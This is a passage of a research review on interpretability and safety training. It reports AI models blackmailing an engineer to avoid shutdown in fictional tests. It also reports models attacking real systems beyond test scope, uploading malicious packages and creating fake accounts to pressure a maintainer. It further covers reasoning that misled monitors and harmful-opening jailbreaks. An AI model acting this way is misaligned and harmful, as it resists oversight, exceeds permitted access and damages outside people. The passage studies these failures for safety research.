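Merullo and colleagues looked in the weights for the difference between recall and reasoning, using the *curvature* of the loss. Curvature describes how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. For one memorised passage, some directions are very steep, because a small change makes the model lose the exact wording. These directions differ between passages, so they look almost flat when averaged over many texts, while directions that matter for many texts stay steep.

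Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so the researchers approximated it for each weight matrix. They measured how strongly typical inputs activate each input direction $j$, written $\mu_j$, and how sensitive the loss is to each output direction $i$, written $\lambda_i$. The curvature of the pair is approximately

$$\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\mu_j.$$

They then kept the pairs with the highest values, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. This edit removed most recitation and spared logical reasoning, but weakened arithmetic and factual recall.

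One word problem shows how the edit affected arithmetic. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same working as the original and correctly got 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to make 220 instead of 260. The edit left the plan for solving the problem intact but damaged the exact calculation. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78%. Facts that appear in many texts apparently come to rely on the same widely used directions as general skills.

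In an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, the edit revealed a general rule that the memorised answers had masked. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised false label for 81.6% of the mislabelled images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the false label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Du and colleagues' addition network also retained a general rule masked by its memorised answers.

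The method is less suited to judging a single output. In one layer of the language model, the flattest half of the directions was 23% more active on memorised text than on other text, but this is an average over many passages. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar limit in image generators, using curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. The measure showed when a generator had begun to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image there were.

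### Flagging unusual reasons

Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious approach in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason, without requiring a person to understand the usual reason or the new one.

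Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the security cameras will show, and in the training data the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Later, a thief tampers with the cameras so that they show the diamond, and the system predicts that it will appear. The predicted picture is the same, but the explanation that covered the training data no longer applies.

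To state this more generally, let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's behaviour on an input $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over trusted data. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

the normal reasons can account for. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while this method looks for unusual processing. An odd input that the model handles in its normal way should pass.

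Christiano hoped that the method might also catch a model that behaved well in training only to avoid detection and later turned against its operators. This depends on the two behaviours having different mechanisms, but a model that always chose whatever best served a hidden goal might produce both by the same mechanism.

When the proposal appeared, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. Researchers testing the idea today therefore use statistical substitutes.

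### Models with planted quirks

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty heuristic when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The tasks included arithmetic, the populations of cities and the sentiment of a text.

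The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with a few of the Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on harder questions with new names of both kinds. A typical detector measured how far a new internal vector $x$ was from the trusted average $\mu$, relative to the normal spread $\Sigma$ of the trusted vectors:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

On arithmetic, the best detectors separated the two modes perfectly or almost perfectly. On other tasks, the results depended on the model. For questions about populations, the best AUROC was 0.987 on Mistral but only 0.581 on Llama, although Llama had learned the quirk. Some of Llama's other low scores are less informative, because on three tasks it had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. The population questions also had a flaw: the right answer was nearly always "true" in the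 easy set and "false" in the hard one.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all the models and tasks. Giving some detectors unlabelled test data in advance raised the best average on Mistral from 0.852 to 0.936. This approach would suit a developer who can tolerate a few early failures, but not one who has to catch the first failure.

It is also unclear how much the detectors responded to the mechanism. Detection was often much easier in an earlier version of the test, which used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because the detectors could recognise the unfamiliar name. Some detectors estimated how much each attention head contributed to the answer, which is closer to Christiano's idea. On average, these detectors did worse than those that only measured distance, although they sometimes did slightly better than chance where the others failed completely.

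### Harmless novelty

A detector that flags new mechanisms will also flag good ones. Suppose the training data contains no attempts to steal the diamond. If the AI later stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason, and the detector may flag this as strongly as tampering. Christiano acknowledged this problem in the original proposal.

False alarms can occur even on familiar inputs. Christiano suggested allowing for a small share $\varepsilon$ of bad reasons in the training data. If reason $k$ explains the normal behaviour with probability $p_k$, a set of reasons $S$ counts as plausibly good when

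$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k.$$

The detector raises an alarm if any such set of reasons fails to explain the new case. Suppose a behaviour has 1,000 equally common harmless reasons and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%. A set that omits one reason still explains 99.9% of the behaviour, but it fails to explain an ordinary input that depends only on that reason, so the input triggers an alarm. A smaller $\varepsilon$ avoids these false alarms, but works only if the training data contain even fewer bad cases.

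When anomalies are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies but also flags 1% of normal inputs, a million inputs will produce 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. In some settings, people could check every alarm. For a model that might betray its operators, Christiano thought it could be acceptable to flag everything unfamiliar and supervise those cases more closely, but this doesn't work when the AI is supposed to find new solutions.

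One proposed remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI foils a theft, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, as they did in training. If a thief fakes both readings, they agree for a different reason. The detector would check whether the readings have their usual shared cause, however that cause came about, so it could accept a clever defence and still flag the tampering. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. It has since recommended a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on the obstacles facing its programme. A later account by an ARC member describes a plan to track structure as a model acquires it in training, and use it to estimate how the model will behave over a given range of inputs.

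## How much of the input space a mechanistic explanation covers

Anomaly detectors check inputs one at a time, while a model is in use. People who rely on a model would rather know in advance which inputs, if any, it gets wrong. Knowing the mechanism might help find failures that ordinary tests miss and prove that no others remain. Proving this is much harder than finding failures, and tests alone can rarely do it.

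### Ten faulty models and three million tests

In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) trained 150 small transformers to verify binary additions. Each model received two ten-bit numbers, each up to 1,023, and a proposed sum, and had to accept the sum only if it was right. Every model first had to pass two checks of 240,000 examples without a mistake. The checks were demanding because each wrong sum differed from the right one in only one bit.

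Ten of the 150 models made between 1 and 29 mistakes each when tested on 3,145,728 further examples. No two failed on the same example, so exposing all ten takes ten well-chosen examples, one per faulty model. Random sampling from the same test set would take 3,010,601 examples, almost 96% of the set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten. At least one model made only one error, which a random sample will probably miss unless it includes most of the set.

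This comparison shows the value of knowing where the errors are, but not how to find them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis chose the ten examples after the full test had located the errors, and they did not examine any model's mechanism. General knowledge of addition helped a little. When they kept only the correct sums and those with one of the three highest bits flipped, the test set shrank to a third of its size and still contained 65 of the 72 known errors. But when they repeated the experiment with twelve-bit numbers, such a subset contained none of the errors made by one of the 44 faulty models.

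Their theorem explains why faults like these are so hard to rule out. A *certificate* is a set of examples that leaves no room for a faulty model: any model of a given design that gets all of them right must also be right on every other input. Suppose a transformer computes the correct function of $n$ input bits. Adding one attention head to its last layer, and six numbers to each vector in its residual stream, makes room for faulty variants. In each variant, the extra head detects one particular pattern in $t$ of the input bits and forces a fixed answer whenever that pattern occurs. On all other inputs, the variant matches the original. There are $2^t$ patterns, and each example can expose the variant for only one of them, so

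$$\text{size of the smallest certificate} \ge 2^t.$$

Since $t$ can be as large as $n$, the only certificate may be the complete list of inputs. For ten-bit additions, which have 31 bits of input, the list has about 2.1 billion entries. Accepting a 1% error rate makes the number of examples manageable, but a model could then be wrong on about 21 million inputs.

The theorem concerns an idealised transformer and faulty variants that could exist, whether or not training would produce them. It also assumes the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the weights might find the extra head directly, so mechanistic analysis could in principle do better than testing.

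### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a brute-force proof can run a model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models, and requires no understanding of the mechanism. An explanation should allow a shorter proof, because one check can cover many inputs that the mechanism handles in the same way.

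The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to into the output. This suggests that the models are weakest when several numbers are just below the largest. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, only about 53% of the attention goes to the 40. The copying step is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 has all four numbers that small.

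A *compact proof* pairs a program that calculates a number from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. In one of the proofs, the program checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For the input 12, 31, 50, 40, these simpler inputs keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 40, and fill the other places with numbers from the same input, as in 12, 12, 50, 40 or 31, 31, 50, 40. Gross and colleagues prove that a model that is right on all these simpler inputs must also be right on the original. Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number.

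| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses the link between attention and size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation does not fit the trained models exactly. The weights also contain small terms that it doesn't cover, and the proof has to assume that these always push the model towards the wrong answer. In the attention scores, the pattern based on size was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. Even so, when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind these scores separately and allowed for the worst combination of leftover terms, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the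 real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the leftover terms don't build up from layer to layer, which would be a serious obstacle to proving guarantees for deeper networks.

A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved, although the average model got only about 13,000 wrong. The proof limits how many failures there can be, but it does not show which of the unproved inputs are real failures.

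### Proofs as a test of the explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Two earlier groups had studied small networks that combine permutations, or reorderings, of a set of objects, and had disagreed about the mechanism. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation and used it to build an idealised copy of each network. For two permutations $x$ and $y$, let $m(x,y)$ be the lead of the right answer over its closest rival in the idealised copy. Let $d(x,y)$ be the most by which the real network could reduce that lead. The real network must be right whenever

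$$m(x,y) > d(x,y).$$

The model's accuracy is guaranteed to be at least the share of pairs that meet this condition. According to the new explanation, the lead is the same for every pair, so one run of the idealised copy is enough to calculate it. With permutations of five objects, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force.

The 100 networks in this experiment had an average accuracy of 100%, but the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45 of them. For most of the others, it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected those networks and found that the explanation did not fit many of them, for example because some of the terms it requires were missing.

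One of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0% for every network. The group that proposed it had supported it with interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not have been using the proposed mechanism, the results still supported it. A good guarantee is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than these interventions were, but a poor one is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be partly right and the proof may guarantee less than it could.

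For at least one network, the guarantee covered 100% of inputs, so understanding a mechanism can sometimes show that no failures remain. But that network has only 14,400 possible inputs, which a computer can test in about two seconds.

Later work has extended the method, but not to whole language models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the MLP layer of modular addition networks, which earlier accounts had left unexplained, as approximating an integral. According to Wu and colleagues, this bounds the error with work that grows only linearly. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a *crosscoder*, a network that re-expresses a model's internal values at many layers as one shared set of features. The proof treats the features as if they acted separately, and the errors from their interactions were too large for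 a useful guarantee about a whole model. The bounds were informative only within single MLP layers.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) checked circuits with an automatic solver. In small models, this worked for circuits that close quotation marks and choose the type of bracket. In a model the size of GPT-2, verification failed for circuits found by the usual search, and the bracket task needed all 144 attention heads for an exact result. Somani verified a quotation-mark circuit with just three connections, but only after replacing the attention heads it used with short programs. Because that circuit was partly built for verification, the result is weaker evidence about what training produces.

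### Simplifications that match only on familiar data

Most explanations describe a simplified version of a network, and the simplification may hold only for the data on which researchers checked it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as bracket matching, then simplified the models' internal values with standard techniques. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on inputs that differed systematically. Some failed where the original succeeded and others succeeded where it failed, so someone using them to predict edge cases could expect errors that never occur and miss those that do. Similarly, in the bracket classifiers that Li and colleagues studied, the effects of ablation on familiar strings were a poor guide to its effects on unfamiliar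 ones.

A mechanistic explanation can stop matching the model very close to the familiar data. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in small image classifiers. The usual search compares a circuit with the full network on sample images. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found this way stayed close to the network's output under all small changes to those images. They then used a verifier, a program that can prove that a limit holds over a continuous range of inputs, at every step of the search. All the resulting circuits met this standard and were only slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, instead of less than a second.

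Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a related problem in language models. Researchers often read features from a stand-in network, such as a sparse autoencoder, instead of from the model itself. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features of the two versions. The average overlap across layers was equivalent to about 11 shared features with GPT-2's autoencoders and about 17 or 18 with Gemma 2 2B's. When another model reworded the whole sentence, the overlap fell to about 5 for GPT-2 and 14 for Gemma. In one of their examples, a small rewording of a request changed its main features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would block the first version and allow the second.

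Some of this instability may come from the models themselves, because swapping in a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word 21% of the time. But the stand-ins also reproduced the model's internal values less accurately in later layers. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders with a verifier cut the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive a rewording.

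Compact proofs answer this objection for small networks, because they limit the difference between the simplified and real versions on every input instead of assuming that it is small. The objection still applies to large models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the more modest aim of proving that a finding on one input also holds for a limited range of nearby inputs, and it still lists loose bounds on GPT-2 among its limitations.

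### Two ways to add on a circle

A correct explanation of one network may be wrong for another that does the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition and varied how far attention could depend on the input. Depending on this setting, a network could learn either the rule that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, or a different rule, which they call the pizza.

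Both rules represent numbers as points on a circle, but the pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. If the angles are $x$ and $y$, the average lies on the line that runs halfway between them, and its distance from the centre is

$$\left|\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\right|.$$

The direction of this line gives $x+y$, but the signal is weak when the two points are almost opposite each other. At frequency 14, with numbers that wrap round at 113, the points for 50 and 54 are 56/113 of a turn apart. Their midpoint is only 0.014 from the centre of a circle of radius 1, so this frequency contributes almost nothing to the answer. A pizza network must rely on its other frequencies for this pair, whereas a clock network's signal doesn't weaken in this way. Researchers who assumed the wrong rule would therefore look for errors on the wrong inputs.

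The practical approach is to check an explanation against each network. Gross and colleagues applied their proofs to 151 networks with different random starting points, and to 604 more trained on lists of other lengths. Once the checking program is written, running it on another network of the same design takes little work, and a poor guarantee is a reason to examine that network more closely. Nobody has an equivalent check for large language models, so an explanation of how one model does arithmetic is only a hypothesis about how another does it.

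### The exceptions that a tidy account leaves out

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) criticise the whole approach. They argue that a large model is too complex to compress into an account people can grasp, and that tidy explanations miss the exceptions, where the risk lies. The name circuits in GPT-2 small support their argument because they missed most of the model's mistakes. So do Quirke and colleagues' maps of their arithmetic models, which left out redundant heads.

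Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They point out that two models with the same test score can work differently, one by a sound method and the other by shortcuts that will fail on new inputs. Examining a model's internals could reveal the shortcuts before they cause visible errors. They argue that this requires explanations that make testable predictions and still hold on other data. They concede that many current explanations fall short, for example because changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once or has different effects on similar inputs.

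They illustrate the standard with an imaginary translation model. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. It might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's stated gender, which would not. Sentences like those in the training data can't show which, so researchers need sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

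The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model met this standard, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict errors that the full model then made. Tidy explanations can therefore help us find exceptions, but only if those exceptions come from the mechanism they describe. Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism still holds for errors that come from the rest of the network, which in a frontier model is nearly all of it. Lee and colleagues propose a standard for explanations but don't show that anyone can meet it at that scale.

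### Patterns in the errors alone

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's failures without looking inside it. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, did this for a calculation based on the Collatz sequence, a well-known subject in number theory. Starting from an odd number $n$, the calculation repeatedly replaces the number with $(3n+1)/2$ until the result is even, then halves it until it is odd again. If the first stage takes $k$ steps and the second takes $k'$, the answer is

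$$\kappa(n) = \frac{\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^k (n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}.$$

For 53, one step gives 80, and four halvings give 5.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, each using a different number base, and their accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7%. All of them learned the combinations of $k$ and $k'$ in the same order, beginning with the shortest calculations. At any point in training, a model was nearly always right on the combinations it had learned and nearly always wrong on the others.

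In models with odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were too large by a factor of exactly two, four or another small power of two, because the models did the right calculation but stopped halving too early. The base-27 model, for example, had learned to halve up to three times after a single upward step. By that rule it would answer 10 for 53, because the upward step gives 80 and halving that three times gives 10. Most of the other errors came from taking too few upward steps. Charton and Narayanan report that about 90% of errors fit such patterns, and elsewhere in the paper they give an average of 97%. In these errors, the model falls back on a calculation it has learned but uses the wrong number of steps.

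This weakens the case that finding edge cases requires mechanistic analysis. But the method depended on an exact theory of the task. Without that theory, a factor of two would not have pointed to a missing halving. The method also needed many errors. The base-27 model made more than 28,000 in a test of 100,000 numbers, while the faulty ten-bit addition models typically made about five in three million. Even in the Collatz study, the patterns were less exact for the best models, which made only about 250 errors each. Their wrong answers were mostly close to the right ones, with about half the digits correct.

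The error patterns also don't explain the mechanism. The numbers of steps depend on the last binary digits of $n$, which are hard to work out when $n$ is written in an odd base. When Charton and Narayanan trained similar transformers only to convert numbers between bases, nearly all failed. Charton and Narayanan call it a mystery how the odd-base models obtain the binary digits that the calculation requires.

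The patterns did not lead to a reliable repair either. Training on more numbers with large values of $k$, where the models failed, raised the base-24 model's accuracy from 99.7% to 100%, but no odd-base model trained this way got more than 1.3% of the answers right.

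## Safety training that holds only under narrow conditions

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests and to stay within the limits of a task. Whether this training works can depend on conditions that nobody intended, much as the one-layer addition model depended on short carries. Some safety training affects little more than the first few words of a reply, and some works only in situations that resemble the training examples.

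### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied refusals in two open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of each model and to its base version, which had no safety training. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the replies were harmful. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

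Opening a reply with a refusal is nearly enough by itself to make the reply safe. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that a sentence beginning as a refusal usually continues as one.

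Safety training could therefore appear to succeed by making these openings likely and changing almost nothing else. To check, Qi and colleagues took prewritten harmful answers and measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's at each token. The two differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The way probabilities multiply helps explain why training might stop there. If $x$ is a request and $h$ a harmful answer whose first token is $h_1$, then

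$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\,P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_{>1}$ is the rest of the answer. Suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The harmful answer then has a probability of only 0.0009, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if the reply ever does start with $h_1$, the rest follows 90% of the time.

The usual training methods do little to correct this. Some train on example replies written by people, who don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Others score the model's own replies, but a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening to penalise.

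The model's refusal depends on its reply starting in the usual way. Otherwise the model continues the text in front of it, as it learned to do before safety training. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, Llama 2's chat version gave a harmful reply in 42.1% of cases. Qi and colleagues reached their diagnosis by comparing predictions, without identifying any circuit. Other researchers have traced refusal to a compact signal inside the model, which makes refusal fragile.

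### Training on replies that recover

The diagnosis suggested training the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came directly after the request, as in ordinary safety training. The rest of the time, it replaced the rest of the harmful answer after its first 1 to 100 tokens. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in harmless requests with the original model's answers.

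The table shows what share of replies from Llama 2's chat version were harmful before and after this training. The last two kinds of test each used two sets of requests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Misleading text added to the request | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Varied settings for choosing words | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

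The first two tests closely resemble the new training examples, so a large improvement there is unsurprising. The others are better evidence for the diagnosis, because the examples didn't include those attacks. They also show its limits, since added text still produced harmful replies to almost a fifth of the requests. The repair made the model only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older model, the share of its replies judged better fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

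Qi and colleagues also used the diagnosis to protect refusals during later training. Companies often train a chat model further on their own data, which can accidentally weaken its refusals. Training Llama 2 to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the researchers kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. The restriction hurt performance more on school mathematics, where the model got 37.4% of answers right instead of 41.7%. If the safety training had worked throughout the reply, protecting five tokens should have helped much less.

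Later work has tried to extend the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between the 20th and the 100th token, average suppression across three models was 2.7 times as strong with the staged method. Models trained with the staged method also resisted harmful openings better.

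A model may still represent a text as harmful while it continues writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this information was hard to read from a model's internal values at the words of a harmful reply. It became much clearer when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, and clearer still as the harmful text grew longer. A developer could use this signal to stop a reply partway through. The addition network also represented something its output did not reflect, when it computed the true sum before giving a memorised false one.

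### Right actions and the reasons for them

Refusing a request in a chat is fairly simple. Models that work as agents, using tools to carry out long tasks, also face situations where a harmful action would help them reach their goal. In an earlier Anthropic study, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated which kinds of training prevent this.

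The researchers first trained the model on examples that resembled the tests. In each one, the model had a strong goal and could have achieved it unethically, but did not. They then tried examples in which the model also reasoned about its values. A third dataset was quite different, because a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

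| Training examples | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored the same on these tests, but the model trained to give advice did best on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test can suppress the tested behaviour without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. They consider this risky because it makes the problem harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude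 Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

Examples of a model declining to blackmail someone fit both a narrow rule about one type of scenario and a general principle, just as the bracket classifiers' training strings fit two rules. The explanations in the better datasets may have made the model more likely to learn the principle. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting probably changed more than the explanations, so this comparison does not isolate their effect.

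Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, then gave them safety training on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed.

Kutasov and colleagues also propose a fallback that would explain the original blackmail. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that a model in an unfamiliar dilemma treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI character would in the fiction it was trained on. Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about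 blackmail.

This explanation rests on experiments with training data and prompts, and nobody has traced the switch inside the model. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanism behind several of their findings, which limits how well they can predict how the methods will work in new settings. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

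### Behavioural evidence from the 2026 incidents

In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic examined the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated.

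The investigators did much of their work by rerunning the model from some point in the record with altered text. When they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence alone, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only 1% of its steps. It could recognise the evidence, but what it had already written and done affected how it interpreted new evidence.

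Recognising that the target might be real did not make the model more likely to stop. When it was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it continued stayed at around 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every rerun. A reminder of the task's limits made the model stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

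Claude Opus 4.7's restraint depended largely on being told that access was not permitted. It attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and it recognised in its reasoning that the company was real. In reruns, it continued to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a real business barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Investigators who assumed that both models had mistaken reality for a simulation would have chosen the wrong remedy for Opus 4.7.

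Like the search for edge cases in small models, these experiments vary one condition at a time to find what the behaviour depends on. But the investigators varied the text and observed only the resulting actions, so they identified the conditions that matter but not the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most severe case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

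*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's actions and stated reasoning in simulated versions of that test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model describes the test as a simulation in its reasoning.

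### Internal evidence and its limits

Anthropic also used two tools to look inside the models for signs that their stated beliefs differed from their internal states. A *natural language autoencoder* turns a model's internal numerical values into a paragraph meant to describe them. The *template lens* measures how closely those values resemble the ones that usually come before a given word.

When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the template lens found slightly more signs of uncertainty, corresponding to words such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model referred to a simulation at 234 steps. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real, although the model's nearby text contained no doubt that they were simulated.

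The investigators also asked Mythos 5 about its actions. In 4% of 2,430 answers that described those actions as harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases about building a justification. Anthropic notes that this result may be innocent, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the autoencoder may only have described that text.

The investigators found similar signs in another model involved in the incidents, an internal research model. These signs appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but then carried on with the task. The investigators found no reliable sign in the answers in which it acknowledged that the target was real and chose to stop.

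Anthropic says the internal evidence on Mythos 5 is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests a mismatch. The autoencoder's output can include invented details, and the template lens scores only single words. Like probes, both tools only observe the model, so they cannot show that a hidden doubt affected its actions or that a drive to finish the task suppressed that doubt. Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and answers more, but recognised that these could be incomplete or biased.

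Written reasoning is also an imperfect safeguard, because it can mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event, but these missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. A reliable internal signal would be valuable because it would not depend on the model's own account.

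Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the developer's published report on the model, says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". That is a firmer conclusion than the one about the incident, where the investigators found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. Both findings can be true, because a model could represent an action as forbidden in one setting and not in another.

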